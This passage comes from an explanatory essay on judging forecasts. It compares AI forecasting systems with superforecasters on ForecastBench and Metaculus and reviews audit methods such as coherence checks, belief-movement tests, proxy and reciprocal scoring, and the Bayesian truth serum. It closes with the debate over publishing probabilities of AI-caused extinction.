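A reader also pointed out that, for a single question, the index is based on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed that the index wasn't guaranteed to be a proper scoring rule, but explained that this did not affect the ranking.

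### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best AI model on ForecastBench. By October 2025, the superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander declared the contest over in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which reported what he had heard at a prediction market conference. One founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. At fair odds, a gambler has at most a 1-in-57,000 chance of doing that, so luck is an unlikely explanation for any one trader. But a market with hundreds of thousands of traders could produce a few such gains by chance.

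Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gave better evidence. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system named on the leaderboard had done before. On the overall score, a test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The same test gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

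A p-value of 0.41 means the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side. The superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 settled questions, so the test could easily miss a real difference. The institute noted that many confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

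Good Judgment objected more strongly in *Not So Fast*, which argues that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while research shows that teams do better. It also says that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are nothing like the problems that decision-makers bring to forecasters. An earlier Good Judgment post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, reports that four Google DeepMind models had passed the superforecasters on dataset questions in March 2026, but only one was still ahead by mid-April. The number of entries is also a problem, and one superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected that with enough attempts "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

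Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result of the comparison, but its objections are sound. They weaken the claim that AI has matched superforecasters at their best more than the claim that AI has become very good at forecasting. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. That is hard to explain as one system's luck, though entries from the same developer are not independent.

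Metaculus avoids most of these problems by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Each season it compares the median or average forecast of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with that of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did (for example, 49% rather than 60%).

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
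|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) published the latest figure on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Pros' lead over the bots had a p-value of 0.935, so the summer season gives no real evidence that either team was better. Metaculus warned against calling such a result a tie when it reported on the spring season. The 95% interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, which rules out a gap as large as those of 2025 but not a small lead for either side. The Pros scored better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often had larger margins on the questions they won.

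The results also depend on which bots Metaculus includes. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of ten bots. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Some skeptics of AI forecasting have changed their minds, including Robert de Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now considers the models close to the best humans, and notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition in August. He works with an AI forecasting company, which is a possible conflict of interest, but readers can check the ranking on the public leaderboard.

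The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as top human forecasters on the kinds of questions these tests ask. Those questions mostly settle within months and have precise resolution criteria. The tests don't show how well either can predict AI policy several years ahead.

### Accurate numbers with unclear reasons

An AI forecaster's explanation of a forecast may have little to do with how it arrived at the number. On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5 could see the current market price for each market question, and Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. A reader who knows the price can predict such a model's forecast without reading its arguments.

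ForecastBench also tests some models on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus compared 30 pairs of these runs, and seeing the price improved the result in 29 of them. The models had a median Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so their own reasoning made the forecasts worse. These were ordinary models with simple instructions, and the leading systems do much better.

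Because ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market price, that price is also the fairest baseline for market questions. Dominus tested 527 entries against it and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was reliably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, beating the price by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. Others had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is reasonable to give their results more credit than if they had been picked afterward as the best of 527.

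The choice of baseline greatly affects how impressive these results look. On their 57 settled market questions, the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.083. That is a skill score of 67% compared with always saying 50%, but 17% compared with the market price, which scored 0.100. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and one explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

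That explanation is at least informative about the number. The explanations from an AI system that the Financial Times tested on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions were also informative. According to Good Judgment, the system was as accurate as the market and, by its own explanation, had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for the April 2026 decision.

It is harder to trace the leading systems' forecasts to their reasons. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives the final probability. Many other systems publish the median of several forecasts, so the published number may not come from any single argument. Bright Line Watch publishes the reasoning of three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside their probabilities for political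 events. Readers can check that reasoning for factual errors, but an explanation can be convincing even if it didn't produce the forecast.

An auditor can measure the accuracy of all these systems without knowing where their forecasts came from. The source matters when someone uses a system's good record to judge its forecasts on a new kind of question. A system that earned its score by adjusting market prices would probably have no price to adjust if asked for the chance that a country will license advanced AI models by 2032, because few such questions have an active market. An auditor would have to test it on questions where it had no price or crowd forecast to follow. Metaculus partly does this by hiding the Pros' forecasts from the bots, though the bots can still search for prices on related events.

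## What can be checked when there is no outcome or no reasoning?

Nobody can give a Brier score to a forecast about 2035 until 2035. If the forecaster published the number without the argument, model or data behind it, an auditor can't examine the reasoning either. But forecasters rarely publish only one number. An auditor can still compare the forecast with the forecaster's other forecasts, with earlier versions of it, and with what other people expect.

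### Forecasts that contradict each other

A set of forecasts is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. A law cannot be 30% likely to pass by the end of 2027 and 25% likely to pass by the end of 2028, because a law that passes by the first date has also passed by the second. An auditor who knows nothing about the legislature can still see that at least one of the numbers is wrong.

Changing both forecasts to 27.5% would improve their combined Brier score whether the law passes in 2027, in 2028 or not at all. But the gain could be as small as 0.001, so the contradiction may be a minor slip. The contradiction also doesn't show which forecast is wrong, or whether the right probability is closer to 5% or 80%.

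Risks over several years are another common source of contradictions. With a steady risk of 10% a year, the chance of getting through five years without the event is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the five-year risk is 41%, not 50%. A five-year risk of 50% would require a yearly risk of about 13%. But a report that gives 10% for next year and a figure other than 41% for five years isn't necessarily inconsistent. The risk may grow over time, or the forecaster may be unsure how large it is. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20% should say 10% for the first year but only 34% for five years.

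Group medians need more care because they may not add up to 100% even when each person's answers do. But if the same people gave a median probability of 30% that an event would happen by 2027 and 25% that it would happen by 2028, some of them must have contradicted themselves.

Readers can also check conditional forecasts against the overall forecast. Sempere's forecasters gave a 2% chance of a US civil war by 2030 with the electoral pact and 1.6% without it, so their overall estimate must lie between those two numbers.

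### Does incoherence predict inaccuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether incoherent AI forecasters are also inaccurate. They used a language model to turn questions from forecasting platforms and news articles into logically related sets, such as a question about an event and one about its opposite. Eight language models from 2024 answered each question separately, and some of the models were tested with several styles of instruction.

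Paleka and colleagues measured the incoherence of forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the trader is guaranteed about 1 cent in their simulated market. If it gives 89% and 1%, the total is also ten points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is nearly 6 cents, because errors near 0% and 100% distort the odds more.

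The table gives the correlation between this measure and the models' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is consistent with A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
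| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Overall, incoherence predicted inaccuracy (a correlation of 0.55) somewhat better than the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam did (0.38). The check on conditional probabilities worked best, while some of the simplest checks were useless or misleading on news questions. The correlations come from a small number of forecasters and are partly due to better models being both more coherent and more accurate. The models are also far weaker than those of 2026.

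Even a fairly accurate forecaster can be incoherent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, gave clearly inconsistent probabilities to more than half of the pairs of opposites.

Making a forecaster coherent doesn't make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers to agree with each other. This made the answers more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither consistency on other checks nor accuracy reliably improved. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, including the one that requires the probabilities of an event happening and not happening to add up to 100%.

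Forecasters can use a spreadsheet to make any set of guesses coherent, so a coherent table of published forecasts is weak evidence of quality. An auditor who can reach the forecasters will learn more by asking them related questions a few days apart, without telling them beforehand which answers will be compared.

### Changing a forecast too much or too little

Forecasters who revise their numbers give an auditor more evidence. If they expect their forecast to be higher next month, they should raise it now, so a rational forecaster's next number should on average equal the current one. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this fact to test whether people revise their beliefs more than the drop in their uncertainty justifies.

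They measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster:

Expected movement = initial uncertainty − expected remaining uncertainty

To see why, take a single revision from p to p′. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). Since p′ equals p on average, the difference is zero on average.

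A forecast that starts at 30% has an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This falls to zero once the question settles, so the forecast's squared changes should add up to 0.21 in expectation. If the forecaster learns nothing until the outcome, there is a 30% chance of a 70-point rise and a 70% chance of a 30-point drop, which gives an expected squared change of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If news arrives gradually, the forecast changes more often, but the expected total is the same.

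A single forecast that moves more than 0.21 proves little. One that goes from 30% to 50%, back to 30%, up to 50%, down to 20% and then to 0% has moved 0.25, which is unremarkable. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a forecast starting at 30% would have to move about 2.5, or more than 60 swings of 20 points, before an auditor could reject rationality at the 5% level. The formula allows for the worst case, so the true threshold is probably lower, but a few revisions would still not reach it.

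An auditor can't reject a single forecast for moving too little either. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing by a deadline, and the forecast falls by one point a week for 30 weeks as nothing happens. Its total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is only 0.003, but the steady decline could be a sensible response to the shrinking time left.

The test needs many forecasts to be useful, but their outcomes don't have to be known yet. If an institute's open forecasts moved by 6.0 in total while their uncertainty fell by 3.0, they moved twice as much as the fall in uncertainty would justify. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when total movement is at least 3.

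Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters from the Good Judgment tournament and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. This seems to be a stable personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. On the betting exchange Betfair, prices during sports matches moved only about 5% too much, and about 1% too much once Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades.

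Unsupported digits can cause excess movement. If each published number has a random error of about five percentage points, the errors add an average of 0.005 to the movement with every revision. Over 42 revisions, they would add 0.21, doubling the expected movement of a forecast that started at 30%. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that random error would have to be around 13 points for forecasts near 50% to explain their result, and thought this implausibly large. It may be more plausible than it sounds, since ordinary forecasters in the same project could usefully distinguish fewer than four levels of probability.

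A forecaster can pass the test with a poor forecast. In simulations, people who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, but then updated correctly, failed barely more often than perfect forecasters. Someone who never changes a forecast also passes until the question settles. Opposite errors can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, so an auditor should look at responses to minor and major news separately.

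The test also works only on probabilities, not dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of changes in an expected value could be rational, because the size of a reasonable change depends on how wide the range of possible values is. The test therefore can't be used on Kokotajlo's forecast for the full automation of coding, which moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. It could be used on a probability of full automation by the end of 2028 that was updated every quarter.

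### What the digits suggest

The digits in a set of forecasts can show how the forecasters produced them. If every number in a report is a multiple of ten, the forecasters probably didn't try to make finer distinctions. A cluster at exactly 50% may mean that they had no idea, rather than that they thought the chances were even.

Suppose a report presents 40 whole-number percentages as the output of a statistical model. If the final digits are spread evenly, about eight of the numbers should end in 0 or 5. If 30 do, somebody has probably rounded or adjusted the results. If none do, the authors may have avoided round numbers to look precise, since having none would happen by chance only about once in 7,500 such reports. The final digits won't be evenly spread if most of the forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, so the auditor should leave those forecasts out.

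Averages from small groups allow a stricter check. If five people each give a whole percentage, their average must be a multiple of 0.2. An average reported as 14.3% means that someone made an arithmetic error, weighted the answers or left a person out. With ten or more people, any first decimal is possible, so the check no longer works.

None of this shows whether a forecast is accurate, and avoiding round numbers did not indicate skill in the Good Judgment data. A non-round number is a reason to ask how the authors got it.

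### Using other forecasts in place of the outcome

An auditor who can't wait for the outcome can compare a forecast with a good estimate of the probability. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the outcome in the Brier score with such an estimate, called a proxy. If the proxy for an export ban is 30%, a forecast of 20% scores (0.20 − 0.30)² = 0.01 and a forecast of 45% scores 0.0225.

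This rewards honest forecasts only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it can miss the true probability on any one question but its errors average out to zero. For their proxy, Witkowski and colleagues averaged a crowd's forecasts and moved the result further from 50%, so that 60% became 69%. They did this because people who each hold a different piece of the evidence tend to be too cautious individually.

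They tested the method on pairs of Good Judgment forecasters and estimated that, with 30 questions, proxy scores picked the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four or fewer questions, proxy scores did slightly better, because a single outcome involves so much luck. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* also reports that closeness to the crowd was a valid and reliable early sign of forecasting talent.

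An auditor can use proxy scoring on forecasts that are already public if someone else has forecast the same question. But it fails when the crowd is badly wrong, as superforecasters were in 2022 about AI reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table uses the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast as a proxy to score two imaginary forecasters, then shows the Brier scores of those two after AI succeeded.

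| Forecast | Score against the proxy | Score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.077 | 0.49 |

The proxy would have made the worse forecaster look almost perfect.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to motivate forecasters on questions that may never be resolved. They divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly should do the same, because their own best estimate is also their best guess at the other team's answer. LEAP used a related idea in its scenario question, asking panelists to predict their colleagues' choices.

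The method depends on several assumptions. Everyone could also win by giving the same lazy answer, such as zero deaths from pandemics in the next century. To rule that out, forecasters must believe that at least some others will put in real effort, and that this effort will lead everyone to similar answers. They also must not collude. Someone with rare information has a reason to ignore it if the other team is unlikely to find it, so Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that nobody will.

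In a test of the incentive, 1,284 people forecast things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead. Some competed for prizes based on accuracy, others for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the rest were entered in a random prize draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the group predicting the superforecasters' forecasts did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

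This is good evidence that predicting other people can motivate honest work. But the questions were short-term and had plenty of data, and the superforecasters on the panel knew they would be scored against real outcomes. Nobody on either team would be scored that way on a question about AI in 2100.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring with two teams of proven forecasters to estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was 110,212, and almost three times as many people had died by the end of September. The forecasters may still have been right about which policies worked best, but their agreement did not guarantee accurate totals.

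According to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reciprocal scoring is even less reliable for AI catastrophes. More effort may not bring forecasters closer to the truth if there is little evidence to find. Future forecasters may also find it easier to predict each other by starting from the public medians of the 2022 existential risk tournament and making small adjustments. Their answers would then converge even if nobody had learned anything, and the narrow range would look like growing knowledge.

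An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing teams with different backgrounds and sources, and by asking them for forecasts before they see any published ones. But no scoring rule can reveal an error that all the teams share.

### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a way to score answers without rewarding people for agreeing with the majority. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted, even if few people gave it.

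Suppose 30% of a panel thinks Congress will require licenses for advanced AI models by 2030, but the panel predicted that only 20% would think so. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. "Yes" therefore scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Panelists can also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

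This rule rewards honest answers because people's own opinions affect what they expect others to think. Someone who expects a licensing law will usually think that view is more common than skeptics think it is. That person therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people will say "yes", so "yes" has the best expected score. The argument requires a large group whose members start with the same assumptions about the population and draw rational conclusions from their own opinions, and real panelists may do neither.

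The truth serum can help with experts who hide unpopular views, but it rewards sincerity rather than accuracy. If everyone on the panel has read the same mistaken report about Congress, they can all answer honestly and be wrong. The method also can't be used on a finished survey if respondents weren't asked to predict other people's answers.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Policy reports often make conditional forecasts, such as "if export controls tighten, there is a 40% chance that China will make its own advanced lithography machines by 2030." If the report also gives a 60% chance without tighter controls, an auditor will eventually be able to score only one of the two numbers.

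This can give advisers a reason to mislead. Suppose an adviser thinks one policy has a 60% chance of success and another has 5%. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24 for the first policy and 0.0475 for the second. The adviser can get the lower, and therefore better, score by claiming that the first policy has a 3% chance, so that the government chooses the second. The false forecast will never be scored because the first policy will not be tried. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study which scoring rules would lead an expert to be honest about both the best action and its likely results.

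Conditional forecasts also don't show what a policy causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which governments are more likely to introduce when many people are dying. A forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that mandates save lives.

The same can happen with export controls. Suppose there is a 50% chance that China is close to making the machines, and that the US is more likely to tighten controls if it is:

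| | China is close | China is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that controls tighten | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of success with tighter controls | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of success without them | 60% | 20% |

Tighter controls reduce China's chance by ten points in both cases. But the correct conditional forecasts are 42% if controls tighten and 28% if they don't, because tighter controls are a sign that China is close. A reader who took the 14-point difference as the policy's effect would wrongly conclude that tighter export controls help China.

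Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately and that everything else stays the same. The answers are then estimates of the policy's effect, but they usually can't be checked against an outcome, so the researchers used reciprocal scoring.

Coherence checks work even on conditional forecasts whose condition never occurs. Suppose a report gives a 50% chance that controls tighten, and puts the chance of some event at 42% in one case and 28% in the other. Those numbers imply an overall chance of 35%. If the same report puts the overall chance at 50%, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

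### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can lead people to prevent the event, and then the outcome is weak evidence of whether the warning was justified. Suppose one analyst gives a 40% chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack and another gives 5%, both assuming that nobody improves security. If nobody does and no attack comes, the outcome favors the second analyst by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. If new security measures cut the risk by nine-tenths, their forecasts imply a 96% and a 99.5% chance of no attack, so the absence of an attack barely helps to show which forecast was better.

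Jurkovic's coin toss estimate applies only if nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. If governments do slow it and humanity survives, nobody will be able to score his forecast.

A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of an impact is close to zero, but that isn't a reason to cancel the deflection. Forecasters can instead estimate the risk if nobody acts. The commenter argues that AI has no clear baseline of this kind, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building useful products.

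Forecasters can make their warnings easier to check by publishing one probability that assumes a specific policy stays in place and another that allows for whatever governments may do. An auditor can score the second whether or not that policy changes. Forecasters can also predict earlier signs of danger that a policy response wouldn't remove, such as AI agents completing a defined attack in a test environment. If neither the harm nor those signs appear, the claim that the warning prevented the harm becomes less convincing.

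### Which checks to try first

The table ranks the methods by how useful they are to someone auditing a published report.

| Method | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence checks | At least one number is wrong | Little, since anyone can make guesses coherent |
| Proxy scoring against proven forecasters | The forecaster disagrees with people who have good records | Some evidence of accuracy, unless they share an error |
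| Movement test on many forecasts | The forecaster overreacts, underreacts or gives noisy numbers | Little about whether the first number was right |
| Reciprocal scoring with a new panel | The published forecast differs from the panel's | Some support, if the panel had evidence and worked independently |
| Bayesian truth serum | Some answers may not be sincere | People probably said what they believed |
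| Digit patterns | Somebody rounded, adjusted or miscalculated | Almost nothing |

Checking coherence comes first because it takes little effort and a clear contradiction cannot be disputed. Proxy scoring comes second because it is the only method here that can provide evidence of accuracy from already published forecasts. That evidence is much stronger for forecasts about an export rule due next year, where the comparison group has a record on similar questions, than for forecasts about an AI catastrophe in 2100.

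## Should unprecedented or distant risks be given a number?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on percentages for human extinction from AI. They accepted that people can put probabilities on unique events in general, and they supported forecasting milestones such as AI's effect on jobs. Narayanan later co-wrote the first LEAP report with Murphy and colleagues.

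### The case against a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a government imposes a burdensome restriction, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, it owes its citizens a justification that reasonable people can examine, and a bare percentage isn't one. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act without seeing their evidence. A forecaster can support a number with the frequency of similar events, a theory or a record of good judgment. They think none of these can support an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI.

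Insurers estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

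A good theory can make up for missing precedents. No giant asteroid has hit Earth in recorded history, but thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI research and government decisions could lead to extinction.

The remaining basis for trusting an estimate is the forecaster's record, but someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting alien landings, and nobody can collect a record on extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should choose policies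 that would do good even if the risk is negligible.

The demand for justification is hard to dispute when the only evidence for a ban is one percentage. But it doesn't establish what a government should do by default, because leaving AI unrestricted also exposes people to a risk, and many of them could reasonably reject the belief that the risk is small.

### How far apart the estimates are

The 2022 existential risk tournament produced these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

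| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper quartile is 48 times their lower one, so it would be pointless to argue over whether the superforecasters' 0.38% should be 0.4%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither side materially changed the other's views. This suggests they didn't disagree simply because they were unaware of each other's reasons.

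A larger survey found even more disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5%, the average 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

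One person can also give two different estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) pairs this with his remark that he actually thinks the existential threat is "more than 50%".

Some of the spread comes from asking different questions. The survey that Kauk used set no deadline, while the tournament asked about risk by 2100. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but $100 billion in damage qualified as a catastrophe. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% for the same year, because LEAP's definition required the death of a tenth of humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*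 (2026) compares that 0.3% with a 25% chance of "human extinction" that it attributes to Dario Amodei, who reportedly said only that things might go "really, really badly".

Agreement between forecasts can also mislead. Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Newer models' answers were closer together than older models' answers. This agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right, because the models have probably learned from the same published estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated dashboard takes the median of four leading models, and in September it gave a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The decimal in that figure deserves little attention, since the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged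 from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### Could a forecasting record expose the error?

Suppose one forecaster says the chance of extinction is 1% and another says it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record on other questions couldn't show whether the first habitually overestimates tiny risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

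The numbers are so large because G makes a mistake on only one question in a hundred. When the true probability is p and G forecasts 1%, the expected Brier score worsens by (0.01 − p)². This averages 0.000033 over the questions with mistakes and 0.00000033 over all questions, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.2.

The essay's figures leave out constant factors. Including them makes the task harder, but letting both forecasters answer the same questions makes it vastly easier, because their scores are then identical on the 99% of questions where they agree:

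| Score | Essay's figure | Separate questions, with constants | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 110,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 80,000 |

An organizer could do better still by asking only about events to which F gives a probability below 1%. About a thousand such questions would be enough under either score, which is a lot for a person but not for an AI forecaster.

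The larger error that worries Narayanan and Kapoor is easier to detect than the one in their thought experiment. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is only about a 5% chance that none happens. Overestimates by a forecaster who keeps giving 1% to coups and epidemics that almost never happen can therefore be detected. Showing that a forecast of one in 100,000 is too high would take about 300,000 such events. Their claim that this kind of overestimate is "simply empirically undetectable" is too strong for rare events in general.

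The scoring argument applies better to AI extinction, since we don't have 300 similar events to check a forecast against. But the difficulty there is the missing reference class, and the scoring argument adds little to that problem. A forecaster's bad record on other rare events would still be some reason to distrust their 1% for extinction.

### What is lost without a number

Officials have to decide how much to spend on AI safety whether or not anyone gives them a percentage. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that speakers at hearings on AI risk already assume the danger is large enough to matter but rarely state how probable they think it is. The unstated assumption still affects the decision, and critics have nothing definite to dispute. Karger compares risk forecasts to surveys of expected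 inflation, which economists have repeated since the 1960s and can use to track changes in opinion.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist and estimated the chance of doom at 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit near 0.015%. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a comparison of two probabilities. A reader replied that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain to support that prediction.

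People without a settled view of the risk must also act. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he justifies such work by reasoning that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. This calculation depends only on the change in risk, not its level. But nobody knows whether mathematicians can cut the risk by 0.1 points, and if they manage a thousandth of that, the figure falls to about eight thousand.

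Numbers can also show what people disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. Both groups, however, gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by then. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI, and the skeptics saw 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about when AI becomes dangerous, which the labels "worried" and "skeptical" would have hidden.

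Two critics in 2026 were more concerned about how the public uses these numbers. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) responds to an estimate of more than 10% from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment. Gold argues that most people will take this for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Publishing the reasoning behind the estimate would help.

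Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, objects that even an accurate forecast can be too broad to guide decisions, a problem that more disclosure wouldn't fix. He recalls a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would want mainframes or laptops. Even with a perfect forecast of the total, the company wouldn't have known what to build. Similarly, a government with an accurate estimate of a 10% chance of extinction wouldn't know whether to worry more about stolen models, automated weapons or AI systems that escape control. It would need separate estimates for each, or scenarios that describe how the harm comes about.

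### Do short-run questions help?

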